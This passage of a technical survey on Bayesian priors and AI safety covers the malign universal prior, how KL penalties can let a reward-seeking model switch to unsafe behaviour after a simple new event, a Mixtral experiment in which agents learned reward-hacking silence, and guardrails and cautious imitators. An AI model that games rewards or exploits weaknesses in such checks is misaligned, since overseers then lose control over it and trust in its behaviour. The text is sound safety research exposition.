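The remaining guarantee is still useful for everyday prediction, but for untried actions the finite version may be no safer than the misspecified coin learner was when it had to judge the button.

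Sterkenburg is sceptical of treating the universal prior as an ideal for real systems to approximate. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of language and cut-offs. Every approximation also loses the ability to learn all computable sequences, which was the reason for admiring the ideal. He argues that the ideal then offers little more than the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He would rather have designers study which assumptions their system makes and when those are appropriate.

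Schmidhuber (2002) proposed the Speed Prior, which penalises long computations and therefore allows a computable prediction strategy. Under this prior, all data that would take more than about $n$ units of computation to produce have a combined probability of $1/n$. This bias would be reasonable if the world took little computation to produce, but a safety mechanism that used it might discount hazards that only a long simulation would reveal.

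### Hypotheses with inhabitants

The universal prior includes every computable world, and some of those worlds may contain intelligent beings. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such beings might try to manipulate anyone who uses the prior. Mark Xu sets out the argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

Xu begins with an imaginary version of Python in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write most long programs in this language is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and add a command to run it. The shortest program for a task may therefore do the task indirectly, through something else that has properties nobody intended.

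The shortest program that predicts what a camera will record might also work indirectly. The universal prior penalises length but not running time, and simulating a whole universe from a simple starting point can take fewer bits than describing one room. Such a universe might develop life. Its inhabitants might work out that learners elsewhere use universal priors, simulate those learners' worlds and arrange for their own universe to output accurate predictions. The program that simulates their universe would then gain posterior weight. The inhabitants could change the prediction to suit their own goals when a learner faces an important decision.

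Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes are enough to specify a universe with goal-directed inhabitants. A learner making an important decision might have a million bytes of observations, so the universe would account for only a small part of the total. The inhabitants could also concentrate on important decisions and on learners whose programming language makes the inhabitants' universe simple. Xu guesses that this focus could increase their weight by a factor of a billion to a trillion, but nobody knows how to calculate the real figures.

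Suppose the inhabitants' program is 40 bits shorter than the true theory and matches it on all the data so far. The learner then favours their program by about a trillion to one. If they make a false prediction, their program loses weight and the true theory may take over, so the limit on total error still holds, but one false prediction might be enough for their purposes.

One objection is that a program which predicts honestly and then cheats must be longer than one that is always honest. Xu replies that the program doesn't need to include instructions to cheat. The program only specifies a simple universe, whose inhabitants decide to cheat for their own reasons. Another objection is that inhabitants of different universes would want different things, so their influence would cancel out. Xu thinks the simplest universe might dominate, or the inhabitants of many universes might coordinate.

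*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* objects on more technical grounds that the inhabitants of a simulated universe can't reliably control what the learner sees. The program has separate instructions for simulating the universe and for choosing which parts of it to output, and the inhabitants can't observe the output. In an example with 80 output instructions and three options for each, there are about $10^{38}$ possibilities, and however intelligent the inhabitants are, they have no evidence about which one the program uses.

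In the discussion under that post, Christiano accepts that the inhabitants would have to guess. But a program that outputs the recordings of one particular camera on Earth also needs very unusual output instructions. The inhabitants could ignore the outputs they can't control and write their message in many of the places that a short program might read. Christiano expects this to give them more weight than the camera. He concedes that the camera has what he considers small advantages, because it exists earlier in history and in a less complicated world. The disagreement is about how many bits each explanation takes, which neither side can calculate.

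The learner may be right to take such beings seriously. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes its author's earlier view that if correct reasoning from the prior implies the learner may be in a simulation, people should take that possibility seriously too, and there is no attack. The author has since partly changed their mind. Whether it counts as an attack may not matter much for safety. A guardrail that approves a harmful action because of what simulators might want has failed the people it was meant to protect, even if its probabilities were reasonable.

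Others question whether the scenario makes sense. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* asks how one element of a search could understand the whole search well enough to steer it. A reply compares the inhabitants to one of ten experts advising a government, because that expert can guess what will make the government trust them. Another commenter thinks the hypothetical itself is confused, because the answer depends on how anyone has access to an uncomputable prior.

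Adding a penalty on running time to the prior might help by reducing the weight of universes that take billions of simulated years to produce anyone. But a fast program might still contain something that wastes time on its own goals. Designers could also choose the programming language at random, using precise historical details that would take a lot of computation to simulate, so that nobody in a simulated universe could prepare for it. Xu notes that this might fail if those details are easy to simulate in some universes.

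In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the problem extends beyond the universal prior. She expects it in any sufficiently powerful AI that favours simple explanations and whose hypotheses are about its own observations. The hypothesis that the AI is in a simulation could explain why it sees the world from its particular position, which a theory of physics leaves open. If she is right, a finite system might face the problem without running the programs in question, because it could reason about them in general terms.

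The guardrail that takes the highest estimate in its checked set would still have a valid bound. If $\alpha$ is small enough to keep the true theory in the set, the inhabitants can raise the guardrail's estimate of harm but can't lower it below the true one, so they could block harmless actions but not get a harmful one approved. A guardrail that averages over the posterior, like the one around the Scientist AI predictor, lacks this protection because a trillion-to-one advantage would let the inhabitants determine the average. But the stricter guardrail needs the tiny $\alpha$ that already led it to block harmless valves. Kosoy describes a similar dilemma for an AI that pauses whenever its hypotheses conflict. If every small conflict counts, it always pauses, but if it ignores hypotheses below some threshold, it may ignore the true one.

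## Keeping a model close to a Bayesian imitator

A broad prior made the guardrail too cautious. A broad prior can also make a safety measure too lax, as happens with a penalty many developers have used when training language models.

Developers first train a base model to predict text that people wrote, then train it further to produce answers that earn a high reward, for example from a model of what human raters prefer. The reward never matches exactly what the developers want, so the new model may learn to produce strange, unhelpful answers that score well. KL regularization counters this by penalising the new model for departing from the base model. If the base model predicts what a trusted person would do, the penalty roughly amounts to a rule against doing anything that person wouldn't do.

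*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that keeping a model close to its base model can fail when the base model is a Bayesian imitator with a universal prior. Such an imitator assigns some probability to behaviour that the trusted person would never show, and a reward-seeking model can adopt that behaviour with only a small measured penalty.

### The price of an unlikely action

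The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which in simplified notation is

$$\max_{\pi}\; E[r(y)] - \beta\,D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ over the new model $\pi$'s answers, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Developers can also set an upper limit on the divergence.

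If the base model takes some action with a probability of one in a million, a model that always takes it has a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Even a limit of 1 nat allows a model to raise the probability of that action to about 9.5%. The penalty fully protects only against actions to which the base model assigns probability zero, because giving them any positive probability makes the divergence infinite.

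A limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event, would be worse. A limit of 1% lets a model cause a catastrophe 1% of the time, even if the base model imitates the trusted person perfectly and would never cause one.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Suppose a trusted person never sends money to strangers, and an imitator assigns a probability of 0.1% to sending it. The divergence of the person from the imitator is 0.001 nats, so the imitator predicts the person very well. A model that always sends the money has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the person.

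Training an imitator makes the first of these numbers small. The universal prior's limit on total log loss also applies to data the person produces. A reward-seeking model produces its own data and can look for places where the imitator is wrong.

### The theorem

Let $\xi$ be the imitator, $U$ a utility function that scores histories from 0 to 1, and $E$ an event that has just happened for the first time. As before, $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for something. Pick any target value $v$ below the highest expected utility that any policy could achieve, as judged by $\xi$'s own predictions of the world. Then there is a policy $\pi$ that does better than $v$ and satisfies

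$$D(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \leq \Delta \ln 2, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d$$

The divergence covers all of the policy's remaining actions. (The paper states a looser constant, but its proof gives this one.) If the utility is the sum of all rewards, $K(U)$ is very small. The third term, where $\xi(h)$ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, specifies when a search for good policies should stop. Rounding the target to within 1% keeps this term to roughly 60 bits even if that probability is $2^{-10^{12}}$. The constant $d$ covers the code for the search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements.

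The proof has four steps:

1. For each policy $\nu$ in the class, construct a copy that behaves like $\nu$ until $E$ happens and then searches for a high-utility policy and follows it.
2. The copy's program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so its prior is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of $\nu$.
3. Until $E$ happens, $\nu$ and its copy make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes this ratio. Since every policy has a copy, the copies together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the posterior.
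4. After $E$, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the high-utility policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio is at most $\Delta \ln 2$.

The table shows what this means for three values of $\Delta$.

| $\Delta$ | Smallest weight on the copies | Largest total penalty | Average over 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 in a million | 14 nats | 0.0014 nats |
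| 100 bits | about $10^{-30}$ | 69 nats | 0.007 nats |
| 1,000 bits | about $10^{-301}$ | 693 nats | 0.07 nats |

With a weight of $10^{-30}$, the switch would never appear in practice when the imitator runs. A reward-seeking model can still make the switch certain, which adds 69 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator, and does so only once. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 6.9 units of reward. If the switch raises the reward from 0.5 to 1 per action, the total gain exceeds the penalty after 14 actions.

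More training data barely increases the divergence from the imitator that the model needs to change its behavior. Events that have already happened can no longer trigger the change, but simple new ones keep occurring. For example, "this is step one trillion" takes only slightly longer to describe than "this is step one thousand". Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Until such an event occurs, the model can behave exactly like the imitator and save all the divergence it is allowed.

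The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists close to the imitator. It doesn't show that training would find this policy or that the policy would be harmful. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent clever enough to take control of its own reward, in a setting where only unsafe strategies of this kind earn near-maximal reward permanently.

### Trouble with the truth in the prior

The off-switch robot with the sign error and the guardrail without the 60% theory both failed because the truth was missing. Here the theorem holds even if the trusted person's policy is in the class and has a posterior of 99.99%. The theorem assumes that the class contains the copies and that the prior penalizes them only for their extra length, and it assumes nothing about the person.

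Similar false copies deterred Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent from causing $E$. Here, the false copies make it seem that the person might follow a reward-maximising policy.

A narrower prior could therefore be safer. If every policy in the class assigned zero probability to a harmful action, no finite budget would allow that action. But the designers would have to know which behaviour to exclude, and if they also excluded the person's real policy, the imitator would settle on a wrong one.

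### A teacher who stops talking

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. Their agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. Mixtral was also the base model for the penalty. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

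An ordinary penalty per token was hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. The researchers therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed budget per conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

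The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short turns leave room for more replies. They used much of their budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used little more of the budget. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for that, and the agent was less successful at keeping the student silent.

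GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the one from the policy with less optimisation:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

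A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does in only one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often. If they are right, the agent differed more from people than from the base model's imitation of them.

They also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, which halved the allowance per token. Empty turns remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Developers should therefore track the total divergence, since the average per token can be low even when a single switch adds a lot of divergence.

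The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator, and the agent didn't need an unprecedented event. Silence is also simple in itself, whereas the behaviour in the theorem is simple because "maximise the reward" is a short instruction.

### KL penalties since 2024

Some cutting-edge language models are no longer trained with a KL penalty, although Cohen and colleagues wrote that all of them were. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, describes removing the penalty as common practice and reports that doing so did not lead to over-optimisation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

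Dropping the penalty is riskier when another model supplies the reward than when a fixed rule checks the answer, according to Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But keeping it may not help much. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on scores from a small judge and checked the results with a stronger one. The model exploited the small judge's errors in much the same way at all five penalty weights they tried, from 0 to 0.1.

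These reward errors can make a KL penalty fail even when the base model is perfect. Suppose a useless answer has a base probability of one in a billion, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 10,000. Giving this answer 1% of the time adds only 0.15 nats of KL divergence and raises the average reward by 100. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if extreme errors are common enough, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured did not appear to have such errors, but the paper warns that future ones might.

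Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on how steeply the reward changes as training adjusts the model. This favours broad plateaus of reward over sharp peaks, where the reward is more often wrong. The new penalty beat the KL penalty across their experiments, though they don't show that it avoids plateaus where the reward is wrong.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that any such method needs someone to audit some of the answers. If an automatic checker accepts some wrong answers, its verdicts alone aren't enough to identify them, and no correction based only on those verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct answers.

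This work suggests that designers have less reason to rely on KL penalties than they had in 2024. None of it tests the 2024 theorem, which is about an ideal imitator that nobody can build.

### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues would keep the penalty but replace the imitator with one from 2021 that asks the demonstrator for help. This imitator keeps a set of plausible policies, chosen by the same rule as the guardrail's, and gives each action the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives it. It asks for help with probability equal to one minus the sum of these values.

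| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | |
| Policy 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | |
| Policy 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | |
| Ordinary average | 0.85 | 0.133 | 0.017 | 0 |
| Lowest probability | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

If the base model used the average of the policies' probabilities, a reward-seeking model could make action C certain with a KL divergence of 4.1 nats from the base model. If the base model used the lowest probability instead, the divergence would be infinite, because at least one policy gives C zero probability. Any policy in the set can rule out an action this way.

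If the trusted person's policy $\mu$ is in the set, the cautious imitator $\nu_\alpha$ never gives an action a higher probability than $\mu$ does. For any policy $\pi$, it follows that

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\alpha) \;\geq\; D(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

So a model that stays within its budget relative to the imitator also stays within that budget relative to the person. The false copies from the theorem may still be in the set, but they can only lower an action's probability. When a simple new event occurs, they cause disagreement, and the system asks for help.

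The reward-seeking model must also be able to decline to act, since every action may have probability zero. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2021 that the sum over all time of the cubed probability that the imitator asks has a finite limit. That limit can be very large. With two actions, a prior of 0.01 on the truth and an $\alpha$ of 0.0005, the imitator could ask at every step for 39 trillion steps without exceeding it.

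The imitator did much better in a toy example, where it learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It had about half a million candidate policies, which always included the agency's real one, and an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, or for roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left.

Commenters in the online discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. One replied that anyone who can extrapolate rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another thought rewards extrapolate further, since a person can recognise a cure for malaria without knowing the steps that lead to it. The 2024 paper accepts that staying close to people may limit superhuman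 performance, and leaves open how to approximate the cautious imitator in practice. A handful of separately trained models might serve as the checked set, but they could all miss the policy that matters.

The guarantee also requires a grain of truth because, as with the guardrail, no $\alpha$ can keep $\mu$ in the set if its prior is zero. Suppose every policy in the class assumes that people take action C by mistake 5% of the time, but the trusted person never does. The lowest probability that any policy in the set assigns to C is then 5%, however small $\alpha$ is. Because the policies agree on this probability, C never prompts a request for help. A reward-seeking model can make C certain with a KL divergence of about 3 nats from the imitator.

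In 2021, Cohen and colleagues thought it plausible that if the best approximation of the person's policy kept bad events unlikely, the imitator would too. That might be enough for an imitator acting alone, but a reward-seeking model can make those unlikely events likely.

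## Bayesian agents that must predict one another

The cautious imitator's guarantee holds only if its hypotheses include the trusted person's policy. This is harder to ensure when the person is also trying to predict the imitator, because the person's policy then depends on the imitator's. Two AI systems that negotiate with each other face the same difficulty, because each one's best action depends on what the other will do. A prior with a grain of truth therefore has to include an agent that makes its own predictions.

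### A regress with two players

If agents A and B each consider a thousand policies the other might be following, and each policy takes up to a million steps to compute, then A needs about a billion steps to predict B by running them all. The same is true of B, so each agent's own policy is too slow to be on the other's list. B could include A's policy by extending its list to policies that take a billion steps, but B would then need about a trillion steps, which is even further over the limit for A's list. For both priors to contain the truth, each agent's list would have to include a policy at least as complex as the agent itself.

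Dropping the time limit doesn't help. If A predicts B by running B's program, and B predicts A the same way, then A simulates B simulating A, and so on, and neither ever reaches a decision. A universal prior has the same problem. It covers every computable world, but an agent that uses it isn't computable, so the prior generally doesn't cover a world that contains a second such agent.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) write in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of policies that also contains the best policies for agents whose priors cover that class.

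### What players gain from a grain of truth

The 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer shows why such a class would be valuable. In their infinitely repeated games, each player knows its own payoffs, sees what the others do, and plays the best response to its beliefs. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε that way:

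$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi'}\, U_i(\pi', \pi_{-i}) - \varepsilon$$

Here $\pi_i$ is player $i$'s strategy, $\pi_{-i}$ is the other players' strategies, and $U_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff, with later rounds counting for less. If every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, play eventually resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε above zero. This happens because the players' forecasts become accurate, so a best response to the forecast is nearly a best response to what the others actually do.

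An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Leike and colleagues consider a small class of policies for the repeated game, each of which cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. A player who expects one of these policies should cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and then defect first. That response is in the class, whatever the player's prior, so two such players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

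This class may no longer contain a Bayesian player's best policy once it includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who has just defected may want to try cooperating again, in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, but no policy in the enlarged class is the first to defect and then returns to cooperation.

### Why a longer list does not help

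In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability in every round.

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, uses this game to show how a prior that looks reasonable can exclude the truth. Each player believes the other is either tossing a fair coin, always showing heads, or always showing tails. If both players give these hypotheses probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, each expects heads with 55% probability, so player 1 shows heads and player 2 shows tails.

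Player 1 has now seen tails, which rules out "always heads", so the best response is to show tails from then on. Player 2 has seen heads and therefore also shows tails. The coins match in every round from the second on.

By then player 2 has seen player 1 show heads once and tails once, so its only remaining hypothesis is that player 1 is flipping a fair coin. Against a fair coin every action is equally good, so player 2 has no reason to stop showing tails. Player 1 goes on showing tails and wins every time. Even after 20 tails in a row, which a fair coin has only about one chance in a million of producing, player 2 still believes the coin is fair because it has no other hypothesis left.

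Each player follows the strategy "respond to the opponent's first move forever", to which the other gave zero probability. The equilibrium's random strategy would be a best response only for a player who gave no weight to "always heads" or "always tails", so both players would have to believe in the equilibrium before the game began.

Adding more strategies to the list doesn't solve the problem. Nachbar proves that in a large class of repeated games, no beliefs allow players both to learn to predict every strategy on the list and to find a best response on it, provided the list treats the players and their actions alike and includes simple variations of its strategies. The theorem covers matching pennies, however patient the players are. The best response to more complicated strategies is more complicated still. A list of all possible strategies would contain the best response, but no forecaster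 can learn to predict them all, for the same reason that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the result to players who randomise and to players who settle for nearly optimal strategies. The proof pairs each strategy with an "evil twin", an opposing strategy against which it does badly. For example, if player 1's strategy is "always heads", its evil twin is "always tails". If player 1 can learn to predict the twin, then showing heads forever can't be a best response, because player 1 would eventually predict tails and switch.

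The same paper discusses players who each believe that the other shows heads with a fixed, unknown probability. But both players learn from past rounds, so neither probability is fixed. Each player in effect believes it is more sophisticated than its opponent. The robot in Milli's obedience game makes a similar assumption about people. It models orders as depending only on the available actions and on fixed weights, so its hypothesis class excludes anyone who changes their orders after noticing how the robot reacts.

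Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that Nachbar requires too much, because players only need to be able to predict the strategies on the list that optimising players would use. In many coordination games, where both players gain by fitting their actions together, an evil twin harms itself as well as its victim, so a player can safely leave it out. This makes Bayesian learning possible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers. The argument doesn't help in matching pennies, where the twin gains by harming its victim.

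A robot and a human who want the same thing are playing something closer to a coordination game than to matching pennies. But Norman's players each know their own payoffs, whereas the robot in an off-switch game has to learn its payoffs from the human it is trying to predict.

### Tastes that the opponent cannot see

The failure doesn't depend on Bayesian learning. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) replaces the money in matching pennies with snacks. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke. If A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each snack.

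Suppose B's payoff is −1 for buying either the cone or the milkshake, +1 for the chips and +1.2 for the coke. If B thinks A will show heads with probability $p$, then B's expected payoff is $1 - 2p$ for showing heads and $2.2p - 1$ for showing tails. These are equal only when $p = 10/21$, or about 0.476. At any other value, a rational B who cares only about the current round shows one side with certainty.

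B's forecast depends only on B's initial beliefs and the moves so far. Ten rounds have about a million possible histories, so B can make at most about a million different forecasts in round 11. B's taste for coke could have been any number in some range, so the probability that it makes B exactly indifferent at one of those forecasts is zero. The same holds for A and for every other round, so both players always show a definite side.

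One of them then loses, and the loser must have forecast badly. If both show heads, B gave a probability below 0.476 to A showing heads, when the true probability was 1. If both show tails, B gave a probability above 0.476 to A showing heads, when the true probability was 0. B's forecast is wrong by at least 0.476 whenever the coins match, and A makes a comparable error whenever they differ.

Foster and Young prove a version of this for players who plan ahead in zero-sum games where every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. If each player's payoffs include small random differences that the opponent doesn't know, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never comes close to equilibrium. The theorem holds for any prior and any way of learning from the opponent's moves.

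If both players in matching pennies forecast each other's moves from past frequencies, their long-run average play approaches the equilibrium's 50:50 split, although typically neither player ever randomises. A designer who checked only the averages would wrongly conclude that the players had learned to play the equilibrium.

### An oracle that can answer at random

To escape the regress, an agent needs a way to predict another agent without running its program. A reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, is an imaginary device that makes this possible. It works as follows:

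1. The programs in question can toss coins and can consult the oracle. Each receives an input $x$, such as the history of a game, and outputs 0 or 1.
2. A query consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$. It asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with a probability greater than $p$.
3. If the probability is above $p$, the oracle must answer yes. If it is below $p$, the oracle must answer no.
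4. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer either way or at random.

When a program never produces an output, the oracle may assign the missing probability to 0, to 1, or partly to each, as long as its answers are consistent.

The obvious threat is a program that queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite. For example, a program $T$ could query the oracle on whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

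| How the oracle answers | Probability that $T$ outputs 1 | Do the rules permit this? |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0 | No, the answer should be no |
| Always no | 1 | No, the answer should be yes |
| Yes 70% of the time | 0.3 | No, it should always answer no |
| Yes 50% of the time | 0.5 | Yes, the probability equals $p$ |

An oracle that had to give definite answers would contradict itself here. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering yes exactly half the time.

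The same method solves matching pennies. Player 1 asks the oracle whether player 2 shows heads with a probability above one half, and shows heads if the answer is yes. Player 2 asks the same about player 1, and shows tails if the answer is yes. If either player were more likely to show one side than the other, the answers would contradict each other, so in the only consistent solution, both show heads half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle rather than from coins the players toss themselves.

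An agent can also find any probability as precisely as it likes. It asks whether the probability is above one half, then whether it is above one quarter or three quarters, depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval this way. Ten questions narrow the probability to an interval about 0.001 wide, without any agent simulating another.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues use the oracle to build the class that had been missing:

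1. List every program that can consult the oracle. Where a program might fail to produce an output, let the oracle fill in the missing probability. Each program then describes a possible environment, which may contain other agents.
2. Give each environment a positive prior weight, for example with a Solomonoff-style prior. A program with access to the oracle can calculate the resulting average prediction, so the agent's own forecast is also in the class.
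3. Calculate the expected value of each available action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and later ones count for less, so the agent can do this to any precision by looking far enough ahead.
4. Choose the best action. Two values may be exactly equal, and no finite calculation can confirm a tie. For actions $a$ and $b$ with values $V(a)$ and $V(b)$, the agent therefore constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability $(V(a) - V(b) + 1)/2$ and asks the oracle whether this is above one half.

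If $a$ is worth 0.7 and $b$ is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes $a$. If the two actions are worth the same, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm.

Every step in computing the agent's policy uses only a program and the oracle, so the policy is itself in the class. An environment containing several such agents is also in the class, and each agent assigns it positive prior probability.

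Wyeth and colleagues explain why this result doesn't contradict the negative ones. Nachbar's theorem requires that for each random strategy in the class, the class also contain a deterministic one that picks among the same actions, but the oracle's class contains random policies with no such counterpart. Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that can be any real number, so that exact ties have probability zero. In the oracle setting, the possible games and policies are countable, and the oracle can influence the agents' forecasts enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

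### Unknown games and agents that predict themselves

Wyeth and colleagues prove that the 2016 paper's class satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, which that paper had only suggested. They construct a forecast that is in the class and gives every policy in the class a positive weight, and show that players who begin with this forecast of one another converge to approximate equilibrium in any computable repeated game. They also remove the earlier paper's requirement that players know the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the present end up choosing nearly at random, although a Bayesian can always find a best response that isn't random.

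All this assumes that the players know which game they are playing. If they don't, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues describe two players who don't know that the game is matching pennies or that they have an opponent. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads, so they win two thirds and one third of the rounds, respectively. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but their dogmatic priors, like the one Leike and Hutter constructed for AIXI, make them believe that any deviation would end all reward forever. They therefore never deviate and never discover that this belief is false.

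Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Players who do this converge to approximate equilibrium in any computable game, even if they start out unaware of one another. Wyeth and colleagues prove that these policies are in the oracle's class, provided the prior weights add up to 1 and a program can calculate them to any precision. The drawback is extra exploration. If a Thompson sampler draws an environment in which an action looks good, it will try that action, even one that a Bayesian agent would believe to be a trap and avoid.

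An agent that plans ahead also has to predict its own actions. AIXI does this by searching through all its possible future actions. Self-AIXI, proposed in 2023, instead keeps a prior over its own policies. It chooses only its current action and predicts the later ones. The original work assumed that the agent's real policy was among those it considered possible, but gave no class for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues show that it is true for the oracle's class. The argument that Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as a full planner still needs a technical condition, and nobody has shown that any such class meets it.

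### Agents that have to stop computing

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable. This means a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. The same is true of the universal prior's forecasts.

The program first looks for rough answers to a few queries. It checks them by running the programs those queries are about for a limited number of steps, then repeats the process with another query, more steps and more precision. If it finds no consistent way to continue, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Because it has only finitely many options at each stage, each answer eventually stops changing, but an answer that has stayed the same for a billion steps may still change later.

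An agent that must act at a particular time therefore has only a provisional oracle, and the theorems don't guarantee how good its forecasts will be by then. Two agents that stop at different stages may rely on different answers. The solution to matching pennies requires the answers to be consistent with each other, so it could fail in this case.

Even with unlimited time, the agents would all have to use the same oracle out of many possible ones. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people. They consider it more reasonable for a single agent predicting itself, and suggest that it might also hold for members of a common culture or the parts of one mind. For an AI system that deals with people or with other developers' AI systems, the result shows that mutual prediction is logically possible, but it gives no reason to expect that a particular prior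 contains a grain of truth.

The convergence theorems also cover only situations that arise in play. Players can predict everything that happens between them and still be wrong about what would happen if one of them deviated. For example, a robot that has always obeyed shutdown orders could forecast its operators' behaviour almost perfectly but have false beliefs about how they would react to a refusal.

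## Planning for a set of possible worlds instead of a single prior

Unlike the coin learner in the background section, which saw the same tosses whatever it believed, an agent partly determines its own data, because it learns mainly about the actions it takes. If its hypothesis class excludes the truth, the best-fitting wrong hypothesis may depend on how the agent behaves. A mistaken belief can then lead to behaviour that keeps producing evidence for that belief.

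### An error that supplies its own evidence

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe an instructor who praises or criticises a student's performance and then watches a second one. The two performances are independent and the comment has no effect, but the instructor assumes that the second performance equals the first plus the effect of the comment and some noise. By chance alone, students who did badly tend to do better the next time, and those who did well tend to do worse. An instructor who criticises every below-average performance and praises every above-average one will therefore conclude that criticism raises performance by 0.8 standard deviations and praise lowers it by as much.

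This leads the instructor to criticise more. Suppose that criticising a good performance carries a penalty of 1.8 times the amount by which it exceeded the average, because unfair criticism harms the instructor's reputation. The instructor ends up criticising everyone who scores below about one standard deviation above the average, which is 84% of students, and never corrects the mistake, even with more data.

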